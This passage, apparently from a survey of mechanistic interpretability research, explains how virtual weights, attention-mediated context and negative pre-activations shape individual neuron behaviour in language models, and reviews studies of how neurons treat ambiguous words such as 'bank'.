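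Large weights are sometimes informative. One feature in the same model responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". Most of the strongest weights are also helpful, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. Vocabulary projection (described in the previous section) would therefore describe this feature well.

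The results are less clear for a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights are for Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves those tokens down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain near the top among the helpful ones. Effectiveness measures the size of a weight's influence, so it can't reliably separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

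### A feature whose token weights mislead

One feature fires strongly only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code that declare one item after another. Yet the newline token's weight to this feature is only weakly positive and ranks far down the list. The largest positive weights come from positions, and the most negative come from other whitespace tokens, although the feature fires weakly on some of these.

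The position weights are misleading because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Their sum is roughly constant and never more than about 30% of what the feature needs to fire.

Most of the input that makes the feature fire comes through attention from earlier code tokens such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, but the other whitespace tokens have negative weights, so they need more of it for the feature to fire. As an invented example, suppose the feature fires above 5 and attention supplies 6. A newline adds 0.1, so the total is 6.1 and the feature fires. Another whitespace token subtracts 4, so the total is 2 and the feature doesn't fire.

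A graph that kept only the largest positive weights would leave out the newline, the feature's main activating token. WeightLens, which checks each token on its own, would probably reject the newline too, because a newline without code before it gets no such input. Sorting by effectiveness puts the newline and the negative whitespace weights near the top. Those negative weights account for most of the feature's selectivity for newlines over other whitespace.

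### How many weights the model can lose

Turner and colleagues also removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats on held-out text. An increase of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 1% lower on average.

| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

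For comparison, the intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats, and guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give 8.32. Removing the same number of weights by size, smallest first, gave a much higher loss, so effectiveness is a better guide than size to which weights can be removed.

Keeping 15% of the 331 million weights still leaves about 50 million, too many for a simple graph. Keeping only 1%, which is roughly the size of the original model, badly damaged the model's predictions. The weights can also be removed individually only in the expanded model, because each virtual weight is a product of the original model's matrices and no edit to the original parameters removes just one.

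Measuring helpfulness for every weight would take too much computation even in this model, so the researchers measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights on a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% never had any effect. Many of the positive values are tiny or indistinguishable from zero. The most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. These figures come from removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

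In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective weights in every family were helpful, and their effectiveness was at least ten times that of any harmful weight. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate effectiveness. An edge near the very top of an effectiveness ranking is therefore probably useful to the model, but one in the middle could be helpful or harmful. Turner and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a simpler graph, and that units such as parts of speech might need fewer connections.

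### Counting how often units are active together

An earlier remedy came from Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, which maps how features interact on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its largest virtual weights led to unrelated features. They therefore adjusted each weight by how strongly the two features are active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from source $i$ to target $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, the adjusted weight is

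$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the weight between two features by the source's average activation, counting each position in proportion to the target's activation there. If the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. For the game feature, this filtered out many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection with a feature for the sport ultimate frisbee.

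TWERA can also reorder the weights drastically. A virtual weight of 2 with a fraction of 0.01 becomes 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a fraction of 5 becomes 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, so the method does more than remove large interference weights. Some connections may rank highly mainly because their features occur in the same texts. These connections are similar to the co-occurrence edges from the first section, although they still need a nonzero weight.

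Inhibition is a more serious problem for token graphs. If "river" always keeps a feature from firing, the two are never active together, and TWERA gives the connection a value of zero. The same would happen to many of the negative whitespace weights in the newline example. The effectiveness score avoids this by recalculating the feature's activation without the weight. Suppose a feature needs an input of 2 to fire and has an input of 1, which includes −3 from "river". Without "river" the input would be 4 and the feature would fire, so the score counts the connection's inhibitory effect.

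Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the method is sensitive to the dataset, because TWERA values can differ so much from the raw weights. The graph could change with the choice of text even when the model's weights stayed the same, which removes much of the advantage of building it from weights.

The same objection applies to effectiveness and helpfulness, which are both averages over text. Turner and colleagues used the model's own training corpus, which is sensible for finding out what training made useful, but outside researchers often don't have that corpus. A weight that does nothing on ordinary text might still matter on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

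### From one layer to many

The small model shows that a trained transformer can contain large weights that only do harm. The "utions" example is especially convincing because the weight connects a token directly to a logit, so a poor choice of transcoder features can't explain it. But the model was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of its interference.

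The evidence from larger models is weaker. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active together. The authors call this suggestive, since their text might have missed the rare cases where those connections matter. (The 2026 study attributes this result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original analysis is of the 18-layer model.)

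The percentages from the pruning experiment shouldn't be applied to large models, because models with many layers have indirect paths that one layer can't have, and most large models also use normalisation. The computation needed for scoring also grows quickly. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which gives hundreds of trillions of possible pairs. Turner and colleagues accept that their scores don't scale well to such models and suggest that approximations that need less computation, like TWERA, may still be useful there.

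They also didn't score connections to individual neurons. In their model, 256 read weights determine a neuron's scores for all 4,096 tokens, so some interference is likely there too. It would be harder to recognise, because an unexpected token on a neuron's list could be either interference or a second thing the neuron really responds to.

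## How surrounding tokens raise or lower a neuron

Context tokens such as "loan" and "river" affect a neuron at "bank" only through attention, so the neuron's read list can't show their effect. For a neuron in the first layer, this route is short enough to write as one sum, and each earlier token's edge is its contribution to that sum.

### The formula for an edge

The first section wrote a head's output as a sum with one piece per source token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the same split to trace transcoder features, and it works equally well for neurons. Taking the dot product of each piece with the read weights $r$ gives the pre-activation at position $t$:

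$$z_t = b + \frac{r \cdot x_t}{\sigma_t} + \sum_{s \le t} \sum_h A^h_{ts}\, \frac{r \cdot W^h_O W^h_V\, \hat{x}_s}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the token's embedding plus its position vector, and $\hat{x}_s$ is the corresponding vector for token $s$ after the normalisation that comes before attention. The second normalisation divides by the scale $\sigma_t$ before the neuron receives its input. The index $h$ runs over the heads.

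The current token contributes directly, through $r \cdot x_t$, and through any heads that attend to it. The sum of these contributions is its own-token drive. Each earlier token $s$ contributes only through attention, and its edge is the sum of its terms over all heads. Attention weights are never negative, so the dot product determines the sign of each term. A head raises the neuron if the vector it copies points along $r$ and lowers it if the vector points the other way.

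Summing over heads matters because looking at one head alone can be misleading. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may have a weight of zero between two tokens because another head already makes that connection.

### A worked example with "bank"

Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and an own-token drive of 1.5 for "bank" and 0.8 for "lender". One head pays 0.2 of its attention to an earlier context word. The dot product for "loan" is 5, so its edge is 0.2 × 5 = 1. For "river" it is −5, so the edge is −1. All other words contribute nothing. These are the pre-activations:

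| Current token | Neither word | After "loan" | After "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| lender | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

With ReLU, the neuron fires weakly on "bank" alone, strongly after "loan" and not at all after "river". Although this looks sense-selective, "loan" raises the pre-activation on "lender" by the same amount, and would do so for any other current token that attended to it equally. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about the logits, where a source token has the same effect on any two tokens that attend to it equally. When contributions simply add, an edge from "loan" to "bank" in such a graph therefore shows the effect that "loan" has on the neuron at any token with the same attention to it, and doesn't mean that the neuron detects the combination of "loan" and "bank".

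The nonlinear function can make the neuron fire only on a specific pair of tokens. If the bias were −2 instead of −1, the pre-activation would be −0.5 on "bank" alone, 0.5 on "bank" after "loan", and −0.2 on "lender" after "loan". The neuron would then fire only on "bank" after "loan", even though every edge is unchanged.

ReLU can also make equal edges look different. With the original bias, "river" lowers the activation on "bank" from 0.5 to 0. It doesn't change the activation on "lender", because that was already 0. Someone who measured activations would draw an edge from "river" to "bank" but not to "lender", although "river" contributes −1 in both cases.

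Attention can make an edge specific too, because it depends on the current token. If "lender" paid "loan" only 0.02 of its attention, the edge would shrink to 0.1, and the neuron wouldn't fire on "lender" after "loan". (Some heads do seem to attend to disambiguating words, which a later section covers.)

A single head can only be so specific, because "bank" attends to "loan" equally for every neuron that reads from the head, and the head copies the same information from "loan" for every current token. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this factored structure in small models without feed-forward layers. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". They call these mistakes bugs, but think the arrangement is probably worthwhile for the model overall. A neuron can suppress some unwanted combinations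 with its threshold, as the example with a bias of −2 shows.

Finding the specific edges requires comparing the final attention weights that "bank" and "lender" give to "loan", and those weights depend on the rest of the text. Raw attention scores aren't comparable between different queries, because adding 10 to every score that "bank" gives would leave its attention weights unchanged.

### Context tokens compete for attention

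The dependence on the rest of the text has another consequence. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, any attention it pays to "loan" is attention it doesn't pay to other tokens. Let $A$ be the attention paid to a context token, $v$ the token's dot product with the neuron (including the scaling), and $m$ the head's total contribution. If the head could no longer attend to that token and spread its attention over the others in proportion, its contribution would fall by

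$$\frac{A}{1-A}\,(v - m)$$

In the worked example, $A$ is 0.2, $v$ is 5 and $m$ is 1, so the fall is 0.25 × 4 = 1. This equals the edge only because the other words contribute nothing. In a text about mortgages, the other words might have an average dot product of 8. The head's total contribution would then be 7.4, and blocking "loan" would raise it to 8. "Loan" still has an edge of +1 by the formula, but its presence lowers the neuron by 0.6.

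A token can also lower the neuron's pre-activation without having an edge. If a word receives half of the head's attention and has a dot product of zero, it halves every other token's edge. After "loan", the pre-activation on "bank" would be 1.0 instead of 1.5. A graph drawn from the formula would omit this word, but a replacement test would detect its effect. This is one reason edges from weights can differ from edges from measured changes even when both calculations are correct.

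### Getting the attention without running every text

The dot products come from the model's weights, but finding the attention weights $A^h_{ts}$ normally requires running the model on each text. Gibson found a way to approximate them for six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The method produces a list of token scores for each neuron, which can be drawn as the context side of a token graph.

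First, Gibson splits each key into a part for position and a part for content. Normalisation mixes the two, because it divides their sum by its length, but that length changes slowly with position for any given token. This allows an approximation in which the attention from position $t$ to position $s$ is

$$A_{ts} \approx \frac{p_s\, c_s}{\sum_j p_j\, c_j}$$

The positional kernel $p_s$ is the attention that position $s$ would get if all the tokens were identical. The content factor $c_s$ depends on the token at $s$ and the current token. A token with a content factor of 2 gets twice the attention that a token with a factor of 1 would get in the same position.

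Gibson tested the split by comparing the approximate attention with the real attention on 100 web texts. The two typically differed by a total variation distance of about 0.05, so about 5% of the attention was on the wrong tokens. The resulting error in a head's contribution is at most this distance times the range of the tokens' dot products. If the dot products ran from −10 to 10, the error would be at most 1.

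The denominator is the difficult part because it includes every token in the text. Some heads have broad kernels, which decay slowly over many positions, and their attention depends only weakly on content. Their denominators average over so many tokens that they barely change between similar texts. Suppose the content factors vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The denominator's standard deviation is then 0.5/√400, or 0.025, if the kernel spreads evenly over 400 tokens, but 0.25 if it covers just four. Real words aren't independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators and found them moderately stable.

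Gibson therefore treats the denominators of the six broad heads as constants. They come from a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words (very common words such as "of" and "the"), so this text supplies just six numbers. The six kernels are similar enough to replace with one median kernel. The heads' combined contribution to neuron $j$ then becomes

$$\sum_s p_s\, k_j(x_s)$$

where $k_j(x_s)$ is a fixed score for the token at position $s$. It adds up that token's content factor times its dot product, divided by the constant denominator, over the six heads. Each word adds its score, weighted by position, whatever the other words are. Gibson compares this to naive Bayes classification, a simple method that treats every word in a document as a separate piece of evidence.

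To find neurons that are sensitive to context, Gibson ranked the vocabulary by the size of each token's score and kept a neuron if the 20th largest was above 5. The threshold was low enough to keep at least 100 neurons. All the experiments together took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

### What the scores show about neuron 704

The clearest example is neuron 704, which fires on Commonwealth English. Its highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "centre", "behaviour" and "organisation", and its lowest-scoring include "favor", "center", "behavior" and "organization". The lists also contain some word stems. "Recogn" raises the neuron and "recognize" lowers it, probably because the tokenizer has a single token for the American spelling and splits the British one after "recogn".

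The neuron responds to more than spelling. "London", "BBC", "NHS" and "Labour" raise its activation, while "Texas", "GOP", "baseball" and "Iowa" lower it. It would probably respond to an article about the NHS that used American spelling, though Gibson doesn't report testing this. Neuron to Graph could record only the words that raise the neuron, so it would miss the ones that lower it.

Neuron 704 was not active on the calibration text, which is good evidence that the method can find behaviour that isn't in that text. However, the published examples give a flattering picture of the neurons as a whole, because Gibson excluded neurons with offensive associations and told the language model that wrote the labels to leave out neurons with many glitch tokens.

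Gibson also checked the approximation against the six heads' actual contribution on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation was 0.9485, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 0.1426. The approximation is accurate enough to tell what kind of text a neuron responds to. It is less informative about whether the neuron will fire, because the comparison leaves out the other heads and the current token's own effect on the neuron.

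The largest errors come from texts with an unusual share of stop words, to which some of the six heads give extra attention. When Gibson tested the approximation on the Bible, it consistently underestimated the contribution to a neuron. Programming code also has unusual denominators, and Gibson suggests calibrating on a piece of code when analyzing it.

### Why "bank" needs its own calculation

Gibson's search always used "the" as the current token, halfway through the longest text the model can read. The scores therefore describe how context affects a neuron at "the", and aren't edges to a token such as "bank". Using "the" is sensible for finding neurons that respond to a text's topic or style, since it appears in almost any context, but it removes the specificity that a token graph is meant to show.

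A graph for "bank" must be recomputed from scratch with "bank" in that position. The query for "bank" changes the content factors and the denominators, and to a lesser extent the kernels, and the scale $\sigma_t$ changes too. The neuron's own-token drive for "bank" must also be added back to the sum, because the neuron may be so far below zero on "bank" that no realistic context could make it fire.

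The other heads in the layer also have to be added back. Some have local kernels, which concentrate on nearby positions, so they are the natural way for "river" to influence "bank" in "river bank". Their denominators average over few tokens, so a constant from one calibration text approximates them poorly. It would be safer to run the model on real sentences containing "bank" and record these heads' attention.

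A single word is also unlikely to determine the sense through the broad heads. If "loan" has a score of 5 and the kernel gives its position a weight of 0.01, it adds only 0.05 to the pre-activation. Thirty financial words with similar scores and weights would add about 1.5. These heads could help disambiguate "bank" in a long article about mortgages, but would help little with "The loan from the bank" at the start of a text.

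The method is harder to extend to newer models because it suits models that add a position vector to each embedding, as GPT-2 does. Llama and many others instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A head can then attend more to "loan" than to "river" at one distance but less at another, so no single content factor describes either word. Gibson's preliminary look at Pythia, a family of models with rotary embeddings, couldn't rule this out.

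### Neurons in later layers

Beyond the first layer, the vector at "loan" may also contain information from other words. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by running the model on particular texts.

In an early attempt, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) traced neuron activations back only as far as attention heads. They studied "next-token neurons", whose write weights closely match one token's embedding. For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts with the highest activations from a pool of 10,000. They then calculated the dot product of every earlier head's output with the neuron's read weights, and counted a head as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

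Some attention heads activate a neuron only in certain contexts. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "as", and one head activates it after phrases like "will be available as early" and "would reach as high", but not after "other kinds of work, such". Another neuron promotes "number", and two heads activate it. One responds to rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and the other to identification numbers, as in "passport number". A list of the neuron's top tokens wouldn't show that different heads respond to these two uses.

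Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then predict its activity on new prompts from the description. The mean score in GPT-2 Large was 0.575, and guessing would give about 0.5, so most descriptions can't have been very informative. Removing a head lowered the probability of the predicted token more on prompts where the head was active than on others. The difference was statistically significant but small, perhaps because other heads do the same job or take over when one is missing.

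This analysis gives edges to neurons from heads rather than from tokens. Turning it into a token graph would require splitting each head's output over its source tokens, as in the formula, and then tracing the vectors at those positions back to the original words.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this tracing with gradients. It explains whole circuits, and one step gives every input token a signed share of a neuron's activation on a given text. This step runs the model once and freezes its nonlinear parts, including the attention weights, at their values on that text. It then multiplies each token's embedding by the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that embedding. Each token's share covers every path from the token to the neuron except those that work by changing where a head attends.

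The calculation also gives each edge of a gated neuron a single number, which weights alone can't do. A gated activation is a product of two dot products. The plain gradient would therefore count it twice, so the method halves the result. Each token gets the average of its shares of the gate's input and the linear input. If "loan" supplies half of the gate's input and none of the linear input, it gets 25% of the activation.

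That share differs from the amount by which the activation would fall without "loan". If the gate's input dropped from 2 to 1, Swish would drop from 1.76 to 0.73, and the activation would fall by almost 60%. The shares are useful for dividing up an activation that occurred, but they only roughly indicate what an edit would do.

Arora and colleagues used these shares to measure how far back a neuron's context extends. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 strongest examples of each, covering both positive and negative activations, in 1,000 web documents. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. They cut the documents to 128 tokens, so they could not have detected dependencies longer than that. A graph with only nearby words could be fairly complete for an early neuron in this model, but it would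 leave out much of what drives a later one.

### Context that acts below zero

In the worked example, ReLU turned every negative pre-activation into zero, so how far "river" pushed the neuron down didn't matter. GELU and Swish keep some of that information. With GELU, the pre-activation of −0.5 on "bank" after "river" gives an activation of −0.15, so the neuron subtracts a little of its write vector. If another word lowered the pre-activation to −2.5, the activation would rise to about −0.02, even though the formula would give that word a negative edge. Anyone building a signed graph therefore has to specify whether its edges refer to the pre-activation or the activation.

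These small values can still matter because the linear input multiplies them in a gated neuron. A gate value of −0.28, close to the lowest that Swish can produce, becomes an activation of −2.8 if the linear input is 10. Gerstner and Schütze found that small negative gate values in the "again" neuron described earlier strengthen a prediction of "again" that is already weakly present in the residual stream.

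*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) provides broader evidence. The researchers looked for neurons whose pre-activations are distributed very differently from a bell curve, and called them Wasserstein neurons after the distance they used to measure this. These neurons tend to give very different values to similar inputs. The researchers took the top 1% in each layer of three models with gated neurons and set only the gate's negative pre-activations to zero.

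This small change made all three models much worse at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. The same change to a random 1% of neurons had much less effect. Since any damage to a model might harm its grammar, Kong and colleagues also clamped the least unusual neurons until the model predicted text equally poorly overall. They had to clamp 20% to 50% of the neurons in each layer to reach that point, yet the grammar scores stayed largely intact.

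Tests of reasoning and comprehension showed the opposite pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping the 1% raised the average error by about 4 percentage points, and clamping the much larger group raised it by about 11. The grammar result is therefore probably not due to general damage to the model. These results also suggest that negative values in ordinary neurons matter collectively, even if few of them matter much individually.

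The extra errors from clamping the 1% of neurons fell mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, not on nouns or verbs. The finding is therefore more about grammar than word meaning, and no one has shown that a neuron uses negative values to separate the senses of a word like "bank". Each intervention on Llama also changed about 143 neurons per layer at once, so the results don't establish how much any one neuron contributes or which context tokens push it below zero.

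Still, the result shows that graphs built from firing tokens omit some of a neuron's behavior. For one Wasserstein neuron, Kong and colleagues listed the ten pairs of similar inputs that it separated most. In eight of the pairs, both pre-activations were negative, but one was much lower than the other. A graph like those from Neuron to Graph would omit the tokens in these eight pairs, because the neuron never fires on them. Including them would require recording the pre-activation at every token and measuring how context changes it, even where the neuron appears to be off.

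## What the graphs show about words with several meanings

An ambiguous word such as "bank" can appear in a neuron's token graph in three main ways.

| Pattern | Example | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| One activating token with separate context branches | "bank" after "loan" and "bank" after "river" | The neuron distinguishes the senses |
| One activating token with no context | "bank" alone | The neuron is sense-blind |
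| Unrelated tokens in separate components | "bank" in one component, "violin" in another | The neuron is polysemantic |

A token graph can show two senses of a word even when the neuron doesn't distinguish them. For example, a graph for "bank" might have one branch for "loan" and another for "river". If the neuron's activation is 4 in both contexts, later layers can't use it to tell which sense is meant. The neuron separates the senses only if its activation differs between them. The clearest sign of this would be a graph in which all the branches belong to one sense, such as "loan", "deposit" and "mortgage".

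Foote and colleagues found some graphs without any context tokens in the first layer of their six-layer model. A neuron with such a graph may well respond to a word regardless of its meaning. But if the word is "bank", for example, the ten texts behind the graph might all use it in the financial sense, and the graph would then not show how the neuron responds to "bank" when it means a riverbank.

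Separate components don't always represent separate concepts, because different words can express the same concept. Liu and colleagues list a neuron whose automatic description links it to "common", "traits", "types" and "thread" when these words identify something that people or things share. Neuron to Graph matches exact tokens, so it could easily put "types" and "thread" in different components even though the neuron seems to have a single role. The same neuron may also be sense-selective for "thread", firing on a common thread but not on sewing thread.

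No published study seems to have tested token graphs as a way to disambiguate words. Foote and colleagues didn't test theirs on text labelled with word senses, and later users of the method don't appear to have either. The best evidence on how neurons treat ambiguous words comes from studies that don't use token graphs.

### Graphs that find senses in a corpus

Computational linguists drew graphs for ambiguous words long before anyone drew them for neurons. They wanted to find a word's senses from text without a dictionary, a task called word-sense induction. *HyperLex* (Véronis, 2003) builds graphs for ten highly ambiguous French nouns from web pages. One noun, "barrage", can mean a dam, a roadblock or a play-off match. In its graph, "production" and "électricité" share an edge because they occur together in texts about dams, while "match", "équipe" (team) and "football" belong to a separate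 group.

Agirre, Martínez and colleagues (2006), in *Two graph-based algorithms for state-of-the-art WSD*, applied the algorithm to English nouns. It has five steps:

1. **Build the graph.** The program collects paragraphs that contain the target word. Every other noun in them becomes a node, and an edge joins two nouns that occur in the same paragraph.
2. **Measure the edges.** The edge between nouns $i$ and $j$ has the length $1 - \max[P(i \mid j),\, P(j \mid i)]$. Suppose "river" occurs in 100 paragraphs, "water" in 50, and both in 40. Then 80% of the paragraphs with "water" also contain "river", so the length is 0.2.
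3. **Choose hubs.** The most frequent noun that has enough close neighbours becomes a hub, which represents one sense. The program rules out its neighbours as hubs and repeats the search until the remaining nouns are too rare.
4. **Build a tree.** The program connects each hub to the target word with an edge of length 0. It then keeps only the shortest set of edges that still connects everything, which leaves every noun under exactly one hub.
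5. **Disambiguate.** For a new occurrence of the target word, each noun nearby adds to the score of its own hub, and adds more if it is close to the hub in the tree. The hub with the highest total wins.

Véronis avoided dictionary definitions because people find them hard to apply. In an earlier experiment, six linguistics students had labelled about 3,700 occurrences of 60 words with the senses in a standard French dictionary. After correction for chance, agreement between pairs of students was only 46% for nouns and 41% for verbs and adjectives. Véronis therefore preferred the term "uses" to "senses". HyperLex found uses that made up only about 1% of a word's occurrences. Véronis had failed to find these by clustering word vectors.

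HyperLex's reported precision was 97% at a recall of 82%, compared with a baseline of 73%. These figures come from people checking the program's answers, and Agirre and colleagues point out that people tend not to contradict an answer they have been given. Agirre and colleagues ran HyperLex on a standard English test, using hand-labelled text to match each hub to a dictionary sense. It got 59.9% of the nouns right with Véronis's settings and 64.6% with tuned settings. Always choosing the most frequent sense got 54.5%, and the best system trained on labelled examples got 72.9%.

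The main difference is that these graphs describe a corpus, while a token graph describes the contexts in which one neuron fires. Two clusters around "bank" in a corpus graph mean that writers use the word in two ways, and the clusters would be there even if no neuron in a model responded differently to the two senses. Comparing the two kinds of graph could be useful, although no one seems to have tried it. If HyperLex finds both a lending cluster and a riverside cluster in a corpus, and a neuron's graph for "bank" contains only words from the lending cluster, the neuron is a good candidate for being sense-selective.

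Counting a token graph's components is not a way to count a word's senses, because the graph includes the activating token. "Loan" and "river" are connected through "bank" even though they go with different senses of it. HyperLex, by contrast, leaves the target word out of the graph while it looks for hubs, since the word occurs with every noun and would connect them all.

More recent disambiguation systems also use graphs, but these graphs have even less to do with neurons. In *SANDWiCH* (2025), for example, the nodes are dictionary definitions.

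### Comparing shared form with shared meaning

The study by Ait Hou and Hwa has the most detailed measurements of how neurons respond to ambiguous words. They wanted to know whether neurons overlap more on two uses of the same word form or on two words with the same meaning. They therefore compared activations on pairs of sentences of four types:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
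| **Same word** | SL: "bank" and "bank", both lenders | PS: "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside |
| **Different word** | SYN: "bank" and "lender" | CL: "bank" and an unrelated word |

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection that people labelled by hand with WordNet senses. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses, although only 251 of them had a usable synonym. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's feed-forward neurons at the last token of the target word. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the activations for the two sentences in each pair. With $S$ for the average similarity of each type of pair, the lexical contribution ratio is

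$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{PS}} - S_{\text{SYN}}}{S_{\text{SL}} - S_{\text{CL}}}$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word form produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. If the similarities are 0.8 for SL, 0.7 for PS, 0.5 for SYN and 0.4 for CL, the ratio is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.4), or 0.5.

The effects of form and meaning were roughly additive in all the models, which makes the ratio easier to interpret. If form adds $F$ to the similarity and meaning adds $M$, then $R_{\text{lex}} = (F - M)/(F + M)$. In the example, $F$ is 0.3 and $M$ is 0.1, so a ratio of 0.5 means that form contributes three times as much as meaning.

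Word form had the larger effect in all nine models, which range from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, though not at every step. By the formula above, form contributed between six and seven times as much as meaning in the first layer and about 1.8 times as much in the last. The Llama 2 model had an average ratio of 0.45.

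The comparison probably exaggerates the role of form somewhat, because two uses of "bank" share the same form, while two synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning and may also differ in tone or grammar. The size of the ratio also depends on the sample. When Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test with 20 nouns in Wikipedia text, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57. They say this closely matches the first result, but only the direction is similar.

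Ait Hou and Hwa also argue that the effect isn't just inherited from the token embeddings, which are the same whatever a word means. In GPT-2, the ratio for the embeddings alone is 0.71. Only the first layer exceeds this, at 0.74, and every later layer is below it. In BERT and ELECTRA, the two bidirectional models, even the first layer is below the embedding ratio. A simpler explanation is that the model starts with the word's identity and its layers gradually add information about the context.

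They also looked for the directions in activation space that represent word form. For 62 words, they subtracted a synonym's average activations from the word's own and found the directions along which these differences varied most. Removing 20 directions lowered the ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 (37%) in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 (51%) in Pythia-1B. The main text gives these percentages for the gap between PS and SYN, but that gap fell by 61% and 66%. The paper also reports that PS rose and SYN fell, which is backwards, since those changes would have widened the gap.

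Removing 50 directions reversed the gap. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that word form occupies a compact part of the space, because 20 directions are less than 1% of the dimensions. However, the differences for 62 words can span at most 62 dimensions, so removing 50 directions would remove most of those differences even if word form were not compact. Finding the directions with one set of words and testing them on another would be more convincing.

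The effect on measures of polysemanticity is hard to state as one number. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form, but the inputs were chosen for their ambiguous words, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary text. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word form, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 were no longer flagged. The average across layers was 10.4%. They regard these figures as lower bounds because the correction covers only 50 neurons per word.

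### Selecting neurons by sense

The ratio covers all the neurons in a layer together. For individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa use a sense selectivity index. If neuron $j$ has the average activations $\mu_A^j$ and $\mu_B^j$ on a word's two senses, and $\sigma^j$ is its standard deviation within a sense, the index is

$$\text{SSI}_j = \frac{|\mu_A^j - \mu_B^j|}{\sigma^j}$$

A neuron is sense-selective for the word if its index is above 2. It is sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. Many neurons are therefore neither. Suppose a neuron's average activation on "bank" is 3 when the word means a lender and 1 when it means a riverside. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the index is 4 and the neuron is sense-selective, but if the standard deviation is 2, the index is 1 and the neuron is neither.

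For a typical word, fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons are sense-selective, or about 25 of the 3,072 in each layer. A search through token graphs should therefore turn up few neurons that clearly separate a given word's senses. The low share partly reflects a strict threshold of 2, which Ait Hou and Hwa describe as the usual cut-off for a large effect, although the conventional cut-off for the statistic they use is 0.8.

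Some of the sense-selective neurons may also appear selective only by chance. The words have between 5 and 15 sentences per sense. If activations follow a bell curve, a neuron with no preference has about a 1.3% chance of scoring above 2 with five sentences per sense, but only about a 0.03% chance with ten. For the words with the fewest sentences, chance alone could produce as many seemingly selective neurons as the study found.

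To check that sense-blind neurons respond to word form, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for form detectors, which are neurons that fire consistently on one word and differently on others. Finding them doesn't require sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective. The two classifications are not fully independent, because a neuron that fires on only one sense of "bank" isn't consistent on "bank", so it is unlikely to count as a form detector. The paper doesn't give the share of all neurons that are sense-blind, which is needed to judge whether 67.3% is high.

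### Whether sense-blind neurons carry meaning together

Two experiments trained classifiers to predict a word's sense from the activations of a group of neurons. Their results for sense-blind neurons look contradictory.

| Neurons | SemCor probe, GPT-2 | Wikipedia test, GPT-2 | Wikipedia test, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
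| Random | 68.9% | not given | not given |
| All | not given | 88.3% | not given |

The two experiments used different criteria to select neurons. The SemCor probe used the thresholds of 2 and 0.5. In the Wikipedia test, the selective group was the top 25% of neurons by selectivity, and the paper doesn't explain how the blind group was chosen. If fewer than 1% of neurons score above 2 for these words too, more than 95% of the selective group in the Wikipedia test wouldn't have qualified for the SemCor probe. The blind groups could differ just as much.

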